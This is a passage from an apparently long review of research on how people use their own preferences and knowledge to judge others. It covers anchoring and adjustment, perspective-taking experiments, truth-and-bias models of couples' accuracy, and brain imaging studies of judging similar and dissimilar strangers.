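Correcting for one's own perspective seems to take time. When 96 other students did a similar task, those in a hurry expected 66% of the sarcastic messages and 28% of the sincere ones to sound sarcastic to the friend. For those who took their time, the figures were 50% and 45%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Students in a hurry also took longer to answer that the friend would hear the message differently from them (1,013 milliseconds on average) than to answer that the friend would hear it the same way (820 milliseconds).

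Offering a prize for accuracy also improved people's estimates. People who knew which cup held Coke and which held Pepsi estimated that 64.8% of uninformed tasters could tell them apart. Those who could win a $50 gift certificate for the best estimate said 54.4%, closer to the actual figure of 50% in a pretest. Some of them may have just picked a safe-looking number near the middle.

The evidence that people stop at the first plausible answer is more mixed. Epley and colleagues asked some students to estimate what percentage of readers would take an email as sincere, and others to give the lowest and highest plausible percentages. The table gives the averages.

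| Background information | Time | Estimate | Plausible range given by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests sarcasm | No pressure | 60.8% | 59.3% to 73.2% |
| Suggests sincerity | No pressure | 78.1% | 64.1% to 78.3% |
| Suggests sarcasm | 3 seconds | 44.3% | 58.6% to 73.1% |
| Suggests sincerity | 3 seconds | 83.1% | 65.0% to 78.2% |

Without time pressure, the estimates fell at the edge of the range nearest to the students' own interpretation. This favours step-by-step adjustment, because averaging their own view with what they knew about the reader should have put the estimates nearer the middle. Under time pressure, the estimates fell outside the range. Step-by-step adjustment doesn't predict this, because people should keep adjusting until they reach a plausible answer. Epley and colleagues suggest that time pressure makes people accept answers they would otherwise reject, and that people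 who state a range think about the problem differently. But if they do think differently, their ranges are a doubtful guide to what the other students found plausible.

Another study used head movements, on the theory that nodding makes people readier to accept an idea. Students nodded or shook their heads while listening to part of a Queen song played backwards, and some had been told to listen for a hidden phrase about marijuana. Among those who had been told, students who nodded estimated that 55% of uninformed listeners would hear the phrase, and students who shook their heads estimated 44%. Among those who hadn't been told, the estimates were 16% for nodding and 28% for shaking. The pattern fits the theory, but neither difference was significant by itself, and the combined effect was barely significant, with 53 participants.

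These studies are good evidence that people find it hard to set aside what they *know*, but they don't show that the same is true of what people *want*. The students could see exactly what the friend was missing, whereas Tom has no such clear sign that Marta doesn't share his ambition.

### Testing adjustment with response times

Tamir and Mitchell applied the idea to attitudes. In the three studies of *Anchoring and adjustment during social inferences*, participants judged the attitudes of a similar or a dissimilar person and also reported their own. If people adjust in steps of size $\delta$ and each step takes time $c$, the time they need for a judgement is

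$$T = T_0 + \frac{c}{\delta}\,|j-s|$$

where $T_0$ is the time for reading the question and responding, $s$ is their own attitude and $j$ is the one they attribute to the other person. Larger gaps should therefore take longer. Tamir and Mitchell found that they did when participants judged a similar person, but not when they judged a dissimilar one. This fits the idea that people start from themselves mainly with those who seem like them.

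People could produce this pattern without consulting their own tastes. Suppose Tom has to judge how much a colleague likes chocolate and opera. He quickly answers 9 for chocolate because nearly everyone likes it, and his own rating happens to be 9 too. Opera takes him longer because tastes vary so much, and he settles on 4, while his own rating is 1. His slower answer is further from his own taste, but only because opera was the harder question. This could also explain why the pattern was missing for dissimilar people, since the easy answers about someone from a very different background may be stereotypes that are far from Tom's own taste. Researchers can account for this by comparing observers who give the same answer to the same question about the same person, and checking whether those whose own taste is further from that answer take longer.

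The kind of bias that Tarantola and colleagues found with snacks doesn't fully explain Tamir and Mitchell's result. In the snack study, participants were quicker to give answers that matched their own taste even when they didn't know that another person was involved, so they can't have been adjusting from their own view towards someone else's. A bias this general should also have appeared when Tamir and Mitchell's participants judged dissimilar people.

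Such a bias could still explain why people are more egocentric in a hurry. In the drift diffusion model, a person who has to answer quickly accepts less evidence, so the two boundaries are closer together. The person in the earlier example, whose starting point was slightly biased, was right 97.2% of the time when she shared her partner's taste and 94.6% when she didn't. With half the distance between the boundaries, the same formula gives 86.4% and 79.7%. Hurrying therefore increases the gap from 2.6 to 6.7 percentage points, even though she never adjusts anything step by step.

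Slower answers and more bias under pressure are therefore weaker evidence of adjustment than they seem. *Model comparison to dual-process accounts* argues that psychologists often describe anchoring and adjustment too loosely to specify a computational model, which makes it hard to compare with rival models. *Testing the similarity-projection hypothesis using the reaction time paradigm* says that Tamir and Mitchell's method is limited and that nobody had examined its robustness well. The underlying process is also disputed. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people adjust from an anchor in a single direction, which the stepwise account requires.

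Differences between groups are easier to explain by how much people correct after starting from themselves. In *Ideological Differences in Anchoring and Adjustment During Social Inferences*, liberals assumed less similarity with members of their own political group than conservatives did, but only when they had time to think. Perhaps both started from themselves and liberals corrected more, although liberals may also have had a different idea of how varied their group is and needed time to recall it.

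Epley and colleagues expected anchoring to be less common with family and close friends, whose views people often know already. Wang, Simpson and Todd (2023) tested this in *Egocentric anchoring-and-adjustment underlies social inferences about known others*. Across eight experiments, they used four sets of questions, on topics including preferences and habits, and had participants judge people who varied in similarity and familiarity. They concluded that people also anchor on themselves and adjust when judging familiar people.

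This is compatible with the finding by Sened and colleagues that people rely more on specific knowledge of a person when that person is familiar, because someone can start from herself and then adjust. Ines could begin with her own love of evenings at home when judging both a stranger and an old friend, then adjust much further for the friend because she remembers how the friend spends her evenings. Her final answers would show more reliance on what she knows about the friend, while her response times could still show that she began with herself.

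### Using oneself without simply projecting

In *The lure of the self*, participants named their favourite and least favourite colours and then learned the preferences of another person, who was partly similar to them. They remembered these preferences successfully, but in several memory and decision tasks they also tended to attribute to the other person colours that they themselves ranked lower. If people only ever started from their own preferences and moved towards someone else's, their mistakes should instead make others look too much like them.

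The researchers suggest that people distance themselves from the preferences they identify with least and associate them with the other person. Another possibility is that people clearly remember their favourites as their own, so when another colour seems familiar from the experiment, they guess that it belonged to the other person.

Either way, the mistakes depended on the observer's own preferences even though she had evidence about the other person, as in interference. A measure of projection that looks only for matching favourites could miss this. If Ines loves red and moderately likes green, and wrongly remembers that Marta loves green, a researcher using that measure will conclude that Ines's own taste had no effect on her memory.

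People can also use their own minds as a guide without detectable bias. In *No signatures of first-person biases in Theory of Mind judgments about thinking*, Berke, Sterling and colleagues showed 300 Americans sliding-block puzzles that a character called Alex was supposedly solving. After a pause, the words "Got it!" appeared, followed by the solution. Participants judged how much of the pause Alex had spent daydreaming instead of thinking. Later they solved other puzzles themselves against the clock.

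All but six participants said they had tried to solve Alex's puzzles in their heads at least some of the time. If they had assumed that Alex thought at their own speed, faster solvers should have suspected more daydreaming. Someone who needs 10 seconds would attribute two thirds of a 30-second pause to daydreaming, while someone who needs 20 seconds would attribute one third. This would produce a negative correlation between solving time and judged daydreaming. Yet the correlation was 0.02 among the 202 people in the simplest analysis (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.16), and 0.04 when the researchers used a computational model to adjust for puzzle difficulty. Any effect of this kind was therefore probably small, though a few timed puzzles measure thinking speed only roughly.

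Berke and colleagues infer that people can correct for their own thinking speed, but participants may not have needed to. By solving a puzzle in her head, a person learns how many moves it takes and how many dead ends it has, and she can judge its difficulty from these without noticing how long she took. This would be a simple case of self-insight, in which a person learns about a problem by working through it herself. Because Alex was fictional, there was no true amount of daydreaming to compare participants' answers with, so the experiment can't show whether this information made anyone more accurate.

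The other person's situation may also matter. In *Less Egocentric Biases in Theory of Mind When Observing Agents*, Pöppel, Kopp and Marsella (2021) had 242 people watch a cartoon figure look for a book that could be on any of three shelves. Some participants could see the book, but the figure couldn't. After the figure checked one shelf, participants predicted whether it would go next to the nearer remaining shelf or to the further one, where the book was. A figure that doesn't know where the book is should try the nearer shelf first, so predicting the further shelf suggests that the participant has attributed their own knowledge to the figure.

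Participants were less likely to make this mistake when the further shelf was much further away. Pöppel and colleagues had predicted this because they expect people to think harder about someone else's mind when one of that person's options is much better than the other. But participants could have improved without thinking about the figure's mind, by assuming that people check nearby places first, especially when the other shelf is a long walk away. Seeing the book also affected predictions at the start of the search, and this effect was stronger in the layout with the distant shelf, so making one option much better doesn't reduce egocentric thinking at every stage.

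### Taking someone's perspective and asking for it

These experiments make it likely that people use themselves as a guide more when judging others who seem similar to them, and can correct their first answer when they have time and a reason to. They provide much less evidence on whether people with similar preferences understand each other better, because in most of them the researchers measured how observers reached a judgement but had no independent record of a real person's preferences to check it against.

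Researchers can test whether relying on oneself makes judgements of others more accurate by changing how much people do it. They often do this by telling people to put themselves in someone else's shoes. In *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), Eyal, Steffel and Epley described experiments of this kind to 336 people, and 68% predicted that the instruction would make participants more accurate.

The trouble is that a person can become more accurate by relying on herself less, without learning anything about the other person. Suppose Ines rates the importance of free time at 9 and would put an average colleague at 5. Left to herself, she guesses 8 for Marta. After an instruction to take Marta's perspective, she moves towards the average and guesses 6. The effect on her accuracy depends entirely on where Marta is:

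| Marta's own rating | Error before the instruction | Error after it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 0 | 2 |

A researcher who picked only topics on which two people disagree would report that perspective taking works. Eyal and colleagues point out that psychologists often choose such cases, for example buyers and sellers or Republicans and Democrats. Someone with real insight could tell the topics on which two people differ from those on which they agree.

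They therefore ran 25 experiments, mostly on tasks where relying less on oneself wouldn't automatically raise the score. In the first 15, participants identified emotions from faces, postures or photographs of eyes, told real smiles from fake ones, or judged whether people in videos were lying. Participants asked to take the other person's perspective reported trying harder to do so than a control group did, by about half a standard deviation, but they were less accurate, by 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.40). A randomly chosen perspective taker would be more accurate than a randomly chosen control participant about 43% of the time.

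The evidence for a drop in accuracy is not very strong, since few of the individual comparisons were significant and one experiment on smiles found a benefit. The evidence against a general improvement is much stronger. Participants also did not do significantly better when Eyal and colleagues told them to think hard, imitate the target's expression or consider similarities and differences. In one experiment, they did significantly worse when told to consult their own feelings. That counts against the idea that feelings are a reliable guide to other minds, although recognising a posed expression is a very different task from explaining a refused promotion.

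The next nine experiments were closer to everyday life: participants predicted the attitudes, preferences or beliefs of partners, spouses, friends or people they had just met and talked to. Again, trying to take the other person's perspective did not reliably improve accuracy. Across the experiments, it made people rely less on their own views, but what they used instead was no more accurate. It also occasionally made them more confident. People may well trust a prediction more after making the effort to imagine another person's life, whether or not it is right.

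In the final experiment, people became more accurate when they learned the other person's views through conversation, but not when they only tried to imagine them. Eyal and colleagues explain this by the need for new information. The self-based prior shows how that works. In the earlier example with four readings of Marta, Ines did best by giving her own preference a weight of 0.5, and her squared error averaged 0.5 across colleagues. If an instruction makes her cut that weight to 0.25 and rely more on the same four readings, her average error becomes

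$$0.25^2 \times 1 + 0.75^2 \times 1 = 0.625$$

If she instead asks Marta and gets an answer with a variance of 1, a quarter of that of her other readings, combining it with what she has reduces the error to 1/3. Asking gives her new information, whereas the instruction changed how she used what she already knew. Correcting people's wrong answers also gives them information, but Payne and colleagues found that a few corrections about some people may not help with others.

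These comparisons don't show whether observers who resemble the target understand them better. To find out, researchers would have to give the perspective-taking instruction to similar and dissimilar observers of the same targets. If taking someone's perspective only weakens projection, it should make similar observers less accurate and dissimilar ones more accurate. If it lets people use self-insight, similar observers should become more accurate.

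Asking the target also gives observers an advantage in many tests of attitudes and preferences, because the researcher treats the target's own report as the correct answer. An observer who has just heard that report only has to remember it. Motives can be harder to establish this way, since a player who took points to hurt his partner would have good reason to say he only wanted the money.

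## Studies of couples, friends and strangers

Couples have had years to ask each other what they want, so if people project less as they learn more about someone, projection should be weak in a long marriage. This is hard to test because the obvious way to score how well two people know each other gives credit for projection.

### What goes into an accuracy score

In a typical study from the early 1950s, two people described themselves on a questionnaire, and one of them then filled it in again as he thought the other had. If his predictions were close to the other person's answers, the researcher credited him with empathy or social sensitivity. In *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, Cronbach (1954) worked out algebraically what such a score contains. He published a journal article on the subject the following year.

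Let $J_i$ be the judge's prediction for question $i$, $T_i$ the target's own answer, and $S_i$ the judge's answer about himself. Inaccuracy and assumed dissimilarity are then

$$A = \sum_i (J_i - T_i)^2, \qquad D = \sum_i (J_i - S_i)^2$$

If the judge uses his own answers as his predictions of the target's, $D$ is 0 and $A$ becomes $\sum_i (S_i - T_i)^2$, so he appears accurate whenever the target resembles him.

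Cronbach criticised researchers who had reported many correlations between accuracy and projection, because the two scores would be linked even if everyone answered at random. Suppose two judges guess at random on a scale from 1 to 9, one using only 4, 5 and 6 and the other using the whole scale. If the targets' answers and the judges' own answers both average 5 with a variance of 4, the average squared distance between guesses and targets' answers will be 4.7 for the first judge and 10.7 for the second. Each judge's guesses will be just as far, on average, from that judge's own answers. The judge who stays near the middle of the scale therefore seems both more accurate and more inclined to project.

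For a judge who rates several targets, Cronbach divided accuracy into four parts:

| Component | What the judge has to know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elevation | Which part of the scale people use | Most people say they enjoy most things |
| Differential elevation | Who gives higher ratings overall | Marta is more enthusiastic than Tom in general |
| Stereotype accuracy | Which items people in general rate highly | People enjoy holidays more than meetings |
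| Differential accuracy | Who rates a particular item unusually highly | Marta enjoys choir more than most, even allowing for her general enthusiasm |

Only the two "differential" components require knowledge of the particular target. Stereotype accuracy is knowledge of the population, which judges can acquire quickly. Cronbach describes a study in which judges estimated how many people would pass each item of a test. The poorest judges' estimates correlated with the real figures at 0.56. After they learned how hard a few of the items were, the correlation rose to 0.73, the same as the best judges had achieved without help.

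An observer can even get a worse score by using real knowledge of individuals. Take a teacher who estimates her pupils' IQs, which have a standard deviation of 16, and suppose that her estimates correlate with the real scores at 0.4. If she gets the average right and spreads her estimates as widely as the real scores, her typical error is

$$\sqrt{16^2 + 16^2 - 2 \times 0.4 \times 16 \times 16} \approx 17.5$$

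A teacher who guessed the average for every pupil would typically be off by only 16. The first teacher does know something about her pupils, but to make the best use of it she would have to shrink the spread of her estimates to 6.4, which would reduce her error to 14.7. Likewise, a wife who tries to describe her husband as an individual could score worse than one who describes the average husband.

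### Separating truth from bias

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by estimating the influence of the target's answer and of the observer's own answer at the same time. For a single question, with every measure standardised to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the regression across couples is

$$J = tT + bS + e$$

where $t$ is now a weight that shows how closely judgements follow the truth, $b$ shows how closely they follow the observer's own answer, and $e$ is everything else. To see what $t$ captures, consider only people who rate free time at 9. If those whose partners are at 8 give higher judgements than those whose partners are at 3, they must be responding to something about their partners, because their own ratings are identical.

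If $r$ is the correlation between the partners' own answers, the correlation between judgement and truth is $t + br$. Suppose $t$ is 0.2 and $b$ is 0.5:

| Actual similarity ($r$) | Accuracy from following the truth ($t$) | Accuracy from projection ($br$) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

Insight is the same in every row, but a researcher who looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that people with similar partners understand them well and people with opposite partners don't understand them at all. Projection does help the people in the top row, whose overall accuracy would fall by about half if they stopped projecting and learned nothing new.

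West and Kenny generalised this approach in 2011 in *The truth and bias model of judgment*. In their model, a bias can be anything that pulls judgements towards it, including the observer's own answer. A constant term shows whether judgements are too high or too low on average. This matters because people could all overestimate their partners' happiness, while those with happier partners still tended to give higher ratings.

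The review *Accuracy and Bias of Judgments in Romantic Relationships* similarly distinguishes directional bias from tracking accuracy, and reports that partners generally have a positive bias and track each other well. But people can also track a similar partner well by projecting. *Accuracy and Biases in Newlyweds' Perceptions of Each Other*, a study of 288 couples, modelled accuracy, positivity and assumed similarity together for this sort of reason, although it aimed to predict how satisfied the couples were.

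### What couples know about each other

Couples project a good deal. Kenny and Acitelli (2001), in *Accuracy and bias in the perception of the partner*, studied 238 dating and married heterosexual couples and found both accuracy and assumed similarity. Assumed similarity was considerably stronger than accuracy, especially on measures linked to the relationship. Men and women differed little, if at all.

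People may project more about the relationship because they want their feelings to be mutual. Someone who loves her evenings with her husband has a motive to believe that he loves them too, but not to believe that he shares her opinion of her boss. Or projecting more may be sensible, if partners usually agree more about their relationship than about other things, because one's own answer is then a better clue to the partner's. Relationship questions on which couples tend to disagree would distinguish the two explanations, since only the first predicts strong projection on those questions.

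The visibility of an attitude probably matters too. In *Accuracy and bias in perceptions of relationship authenticity* (2020), 107 heterosexual couples rated themselves and their partners on willingness to increase intimacy and on aversion to deception. Their judgements of willingness to increase intimacy were partly accurate and partly based on assumed similarity. Their judgements of aversion to deception also depended strongly on assumed similarity, but there was no evidence that they were accurate.

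That difference makes sense, because a partner who wants more intimacy will usually show it, while a partner who deceives successfully leaves no evidence. The result also suggests how suspicion can arise. A person who is comfortable with lying will tend to think that his partner is too, and will be right only if they happen to be alike. However, the sample was too small to rule out slight accuracy. Even if the 214 people's judgements were independent, a conventional test would miss a true partial correlation of 0.1 about two times in three.

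Wishful thinking can also look like projection. Murray, Holmes and Griffin (1996), in *The Benefits of Positive Illusions*, had members of dating and married couples rate themselves, their partners, a typical partner and an ideal partner. People's impressions of their partners reflected their own self-images and ideals more than the partners' self-ratings. Measuring ideals separately helps to distinguish wishful thinking from projection, because many people presumably want a partner like themselves. If Ines is patient, wants a patient husband and believes she has one, a regression that left out her ideal would count her wishful thinking as projection.

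Studies of this kind probably overestimate projection somewhat, because the same person provides both $J$ and $S$. Some people give high ratings to everything, which raises both measures. If this habit accounted for 30% of the variance in each, the two measures would correlate at 0.3 even if nobody projected.

Errors in measuring the truth have a similar effect. Suppose people's judgments depend only on their partner's real attitude, with a weight of 0.5, and partners' attitudes correlate at 0.6. If 30% of the variance in the partner's self-report is noise, the regression will on average give a $t$ of 0.36 and a $b$ of 0.12. The projection that $b$ indicates is spurious, and appears because the observer's own attitude is a clue to the part of the partner's real attitude that the questionnaire missed.

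These problems make the size of the bias uncertain, but they probably don't explain all of it, since Kenny and Acitelli found that the bias was considerably stronger than accuracy. If people first judged their partners by their own preferences and then revised those judgments as well as they could, their own preferences should have little effect after years together, unless partners provide much noisier evidence than one would expect. So couples either learn less from each other than they could or don't fully use what they learn.

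### Partners who chose each other

None of this shows whether *similar* couples understand each other better, because the regression assumes that $t$ is the same for everyone. On the self-insight explanation, $t$ should be higher when partners are alike. One could test this by estimating $t$ separately for similar and dissimilar couples, but it is hard to estimate for similar ones. When partners give nearly the same answers, someone who judges their partner accurately and someone who projects their own answers make nearly the same judgements. The number of couples needed to estimate $t$ with a given precision grows in proportion to $1/(1-r^2)$, where $r$ is the similarity between partners. A similarity of 0.95 requires about ten times as many couples as a similarity of 0.

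A better way is to sort couples by how alike they are on one set of questions and estimate $t$ on another, where they agree less. If Ines shares most of her husband's values but differs with him about religion, and she understands his religious views better than a wife who shared few of his values would, that would suggest that similarity provides some insight, as long as both sets of couples had equal opportunities to learn about each other.

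Even if similar couples read each other more accurately, that probably wouldn't show that similarity causes accuracy. People who choose similar partners may do so partly because they already find them easy to understand. Couples who misread each other badly may separate before any researcher recruits them. A couple who talk every evening may come to share opinions and also learn a lot about each other, so similarity and accuracy would rise together even if neither caused the other.

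Acting on a mistaken judgement can even make it true. Suppose Ines wrongly believes that her husband loves hiking and takes him to the hills every weekend until he does. A researcher who visits them after five years will conclude that she understands him well.

Unlike couples and friends, twins don't choose each other. In *The role of projection and empathic accuracy in dyadic perception*, Neyer, Banse and Asendorpf (1999) studied 108 pairs of older twins, some identical and some same-sex fraternal. Each twin judged themselves and their co-twin on three measures: an emotional sensitivity task, a sorting of situations by the emotions they arouse, and personality traits.

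Projection was significantly higher than accuracy or actual similarity. The twins' descriptions of each other resembled their self-descriptions almost as closely as the reliability of their judgements allowed. They had known each other all their lives, but evidently still used themselves as a guide, and they greatly overestimated their similarity. Accuracy was much weaker once the researchers controlled for projection. Neyer and colleagues conclude that the twins had gained accuracy from "valid projection", which is the $br$ part of the regression.

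Their method compared whole sets of answers within each pair, so it has one of the problems Cronbach identified. Most people say that they are more honest than cruel, so even two strangers' self-descriptions will tend to correlate. Unless a researcher first subtracts the average answer to each question, someone who describes both herself and her sister as normal people will seem to be projecting. Some of the twins' apparent projection may therefore have been knowledge of what people are generally like.

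Neyer and colleagues expected identical and fraternal twins to differ, but found no difference in actual similarity, accuracy or projection on any of the three tasks. The comparison might have been a good test of self-insight if the identical twins had been more alike and therefore read each other better. Since they were no more alike, we can't tell from their equal accuracy what effect greater similarity would have had.

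Randomly assigned roommates would make a better test, because their similarity at the start would be a matter of chance. Researchers could measure students' values before they moved in, then measure every few months how well roommates understood each other and how their similarity had changed. If the self-insight explanation is right, $t$ should rise faster for roommates who began with similar values, even on questions where they differed. It might also rise faster because those roommates spent more time together, so researchers would need to record that time too.

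### Judging strangers

Strangers haven't chosen each other or grown alike, and an observer who sees only a photograph has almost no evidence about the person in it. Any strong relation between how observers describe themselves and how they judge that person must come mainly from the observers. Tan and colleagues used this situation to study the Dark Factor of Personality, a proposed disposition that combines a willingness to exploit others with a fear of being exploited. According to the theory, the two go together because believing that others can't be trusted justifies taking advantage of them.

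In all five of Tan and colleagues' studies, people who scored higher on the Dark Factor also attributed more of it to strangers. The target was a "typical" person in the first study and someone in a photograph in the other four. In the two studies that examined sex, the link was no different when the observer and target were the same sex. A difference might be expected if people assume similarity mainly with those who resemble them, but sex may be too broad a category to make a stranger seem similar.

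The last two studies found the stronger assumed similarity with attractive strangers mentioned earlier. If observers had simply thought better of attractive strangers, they would all have rated them more favourably, but their ratings wouldn't necessarily have followed their own scores more closely. The result therefore fits what Sened and colleagues found for liking.

The correlation doesn't have to come from projection, though. A man may exploit others *because* he has concluded, perhaps after some bad experiences, that they would exploit him. The Dark Factor also includes distrust by definition, so people with high scores should have a low opinion of strangers even if they don't project their own character onto them. This may be one reason Stanley and colleagues found no clear projection in the dictator games, where choices about points don't directly measure distrust.

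These studies measured how much people assumed others were like themselves rather than how accurately they read them. They do suggest that the least trustworthy people are the quickest to suspect a stranger, which fits the prediction that competitive observers start out more suspicious of everyone.

### Having been through the same thing

Many people believe that you have to have been through something to understand it. This is a version of the self-insight explanation, based on shared experience instead of shared preference. Hodges and colleagues tested it in *Giving birth to empathy* (2010), using videos of new mothers talking about becoming a mother. The observers were other new mothers, women pregnant with their first child and women who had never been pregnant.

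The researchers distinguished three things that people often call empathy: how accurately an observer inferred what the mother in the video had been thinking, how much sympathy the observer felt for her, and whether she felt that the observer understood her. Observers who had been through the same thing as the mother felt more sympathy, and the mothers felt better understood by them, but shared experience had little effect on accuracy.

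The mothers may have felt better understood simply because they believed that another mother must know what it's like. So a target's feeling of being understood is a poor measure of accuracy, especially in research on similarity, where similarity alone can produce that feeling.

The result counts against a large general benefit from shared experience, but observers had the difficult task of inferring what a mother was thinking at one moment of a conversation. Knowing what it's like to have a baby may not help with that, because she could have been thinking about something unrelated, such as the camera. It might help more in explaining why she went back to work after six weeks. The observers also shared an event with the mothers, but not necessarily any values. A mother who loved being at home with her baby would explain an early return to work quite differently from one who longed for the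 office.

Feeling similar to someone can even make people less accurate about what that person feels. In the four studies of *Different faces of empathy* (2020), Israelashvili, Sauter and Fischer showed about 800 people videos of others describing painful events in their own lives. The observers rated what the speaker had felt, and the researchers compared these ratings with the speaker's own. Observers were less accurate if they had been through something similar, or if the researchers had prompted them to think about how they themselves would react.

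The first of these findings is a correlation, and people who have suffered a particular loss may differ from others in many ways. The second comes from an experiment, which makes it more likely that attending to one's own reactions is partly responsible for the lower accuracy. Observers with similar experiences also felt more distressed after watching, which partly explained their lower accuracy. The speaker was providing evidence throughout, so the observers' own reactions seem to have interfered with their use of it.

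The regression shows how a shared experience could have this effect. Suppose people who have been through the same kind of event feel only somewhat alike about it, with an $r$ of 0.3. An observer who attends mainly to the speaker might have a $t$ of 0.4 and a $b$ of 0.2, for an accuracy of 0.46. If the story reminds her of her own divorce and the weights become 0.2 and 0.5, her accuracy falls to 0.35. If she and the speaker had felt much the same way about their divorces, with an $r$ of 0.9, her accuracy would have risen slightly, from 0.58 to 0.65, even though she was attending less to the speaker.

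## Brain imaging studies

When a speaker describes a divorce, an observer who recalls her own may give the same answer as one who attends to the speaker, so some researchers have used brain imaging to try to tell the two apart. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow changes in the activity of nearby neurons by a few seconds. Each point in the image reflects the combined activity of a huge number of neurons, and one region can contribute to many kinds of thought, so two tasks can activate the same place without relying on the same process.

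### Political allies and opponents

In *Dissociable Medial Prefrontal Contributions to Judgments of Similar and Dissimilar Others*, Mitchell, Macrae and Banaji (2006) asked 15 students in the Boston area to judge two strangers of their own sex, a liberal student and a conservative fundamentalist Christian. The researchers had invented the strangers but told participants both were real users of a dating site. In the scanner, participants answered 66 questions about opinions and tastes, such as whether someone would look forward to going home for Thanksgiving. They answered some for themselves and some as they thought each stranger would.

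Afterwards, participants used two keys to sort photographs of the strangers and words such as "me". People usually do this faster when "me" shares a key with someone they associate with themselves. Mitchell and colleagues used the difference in speed to divide participants into eight who associated themselves more strongly with the liberal and seven who did so less strongly.

Mitchell and colleagues compared how the two groups' brains responded to the two strangers, and found differences in the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the front of the brain. A lower (ventral) part was more active when participants judged the stranger who counted as similar, and an upper (dorsal) part was more active when they judged the other one. When participants predicted that a stranger would give the same answer as they did, the ventral part was about as active as when they answered for themselves.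 It was less active when they predicted a different answer. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people consult their own thoughts and feelings to judge similar others, as simulation theory proposes, and judge dissimilar people in some other way.

The grouping is a weak point. The seven people who counted as similar to the conservative were on average only 13 milliseconds faster when "me" and the conservative shared a key. With a standard deviation of 39 milliseconds, this is indistinguishable from no association. Only three of the 15 participants placed themselves on the conservative side of a political scale, so at least four of the seven didn't call themselves conservative.

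The size of the effect is also hard to judge, because the researchers searched the brain for places where the groups differed and then measured the difference in those same places. This makes the difference look larger than it is.

Liking is another possible explanation, because participants felt more positive about the similar stranger. Ventral activity correlated with this feeling (0.58) about as strongly as with similarity (0.54). Mitchell and colleagues still favour similarity, partly because dorsal activity was related to similarity but not reliably to liking. They acknowledge that similarity and liking are hard to separate.

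### Attempts to repeat the finding

Some later work supports the distinction. Jenkins, Macrae and Mitchell (2008), in *Repetition suppression of ventromedial prefrontal activity during judgments of self and others*, relied on the tendency of neurons to respond less to something they have just processed. If judging a similar person and judging oneself involve the same neurons, the second judgment should produce a weaker response. They reported this weaker response in the ventral region, which is better evidence of a shared process than finding that both tasks activate the same region.

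The review *Three Ways in Which Midline Regions Contribute to Self-Evaluation* reports that studies have consistently found more dorsal activity when people judge a stranger to be less like themselves. It describes a theory that the dorsal region corrects an initial estimate based on oneself, as in anchoring and adjustment. But the two studies it cites share an author, Mitchell, and the relevant measure is the gap between people's own preferences and those they attribute to the stranger. That gap measures assumed similarity, so it doesn't show whether the correction made anyone more accurate.

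*Clan mentality* (2010), a larger project led by Fenna Krienen, did not find the effect of similarity in four experiments with 98 people in total. The researchers identified regions along the midline of the brain by having people make judgements about themselves. These regions responded more to friends than to strangers, whether or not the friends shared the participant's views. Similarity made no difference even when all the targets were strangers. In the last experiment, these regions responded more to dissimilar friends than to similar strangers.

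The region might therefore respond to how much someone matters to the observer. *On the Role of the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex in Self-Processing* proposes an explanation of this kind, in which the ventral region assigns value. Participants in the 2006 study may have cared more about the stranger they liked.

*The dorsomedial prefrontal cortex computes task-invariant relative subjective value* (Piva, Velnoskey and colleagues, 2019) reports a different pattern again. Twenty people chose between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later, both for themselves and for someone much more or much less patient. The ventral and dorsal regions were both more active when people chose for the other person. Another 21 people chose between gambles for themselves and for a fictional person whose attitude to risk matched their own, and no region was more active for the other person. This fits the idea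 that people treat similar others much like themselves, but the two groups also did different tasks, which could explain the difference.

Piva and colleagues also looked at the pattern of activity within each region. In the dorsal region, the pattern reflected how much better one option was than the other, and it was similar whether people were choosing for themselves or for someone else. This is more specific than finding that the same region is active in both cases, but it doesn't show how people worked out which option the other person would prefer. They had already learned that person's preferences from feedback, with an accuracy of almost 90%, so they could have relied on that feedback alone and still shown the same pattern.

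### Trying to separate projection from simulation

In the colour experiment, Schurz and colleagues tried to find out whether using oneself as a guide always involves simulation. Students in the scanner saw 20 pairs of colours. Each pair appeared four times for each kind of choice (their own, a student's and a retiree's) and four times in a control task, in which the students said whether they had just seen the same pair.

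The researchers looked for regions that were more active for one's own choices than for the control task, and more active for the student than for the retiree. They expected this pattern to be strongest for two shades of one colour, the case meant to encourage simulation. The ventral medial prefrontal cortex and the precuneus, a region further back on the midline, showed signs of the pattern, but it was not significantly stronger for shades than for clearly different colours. Schurz and colleagues conclude that people use themselves as a guide whether or not a theory is available, and that doing so isn't limited to simulation.

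With 24 participants, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the two conditions were the same. In fact, activity in the ventral region differed significantly between student and retiree only when the colours were clearly different. The study also didn't reproduce the dorsal half of the 2006 result. The regions more active for the retiree than for the student were in the parietal lobe and on the outer side of the frontal lobe, not in the medial prefrontal cortex.

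Parts of the right frontal and parietal lobes were more active when students predicted another student's choice of colour than when they made their own, but only when the colours were clearly different. Schurz and colleagues take this as a sign of theorising, because other studies had linked these regions to sorting colours into categories. But a student might sort colours into blues and greens without applying any theory about who likes blue.

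The students may not have needed either method. They saw the same pairs in every task, so they could have remembered their own choices and given the same answers for the other student. Schurz and colleagues suggest that activity in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, might reflect this. Giving one's own remembered answer for someone else is projection, but it doesn't require making the decision again.

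### Guessing tastes from a face

In *Dorsomedial prefrontal cortex activity predicts the accuracy in estimating others' preferences*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2013) checked participants' predictions against the tastes of real people. Of the studies so far, only the one on patience allowed such a check. The researchers showed 22 women a stranger's face for three seconds, then a film poster or a food, and asked how much the stranger liked it. The nine strangers, also women, had already rated the same items. The researchers chose items that people disagreed about, so that guessing from popular taste would work less well, and paid participants extra for doing better than chance.

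Participants correctly guessed whether the stranger liked or disliked the item 62% of the time, where chance was 50%. Their guesses correlated with their own preferences (0.52 on average) and with what they believed most people liked (0.65). Kang and colleagues say that accuracy stayed above chance after they controlled for both. If so, participants learned something about a particular stranger's tastes from her face, which neither projection nor beliefs about most people's tastes can explain.

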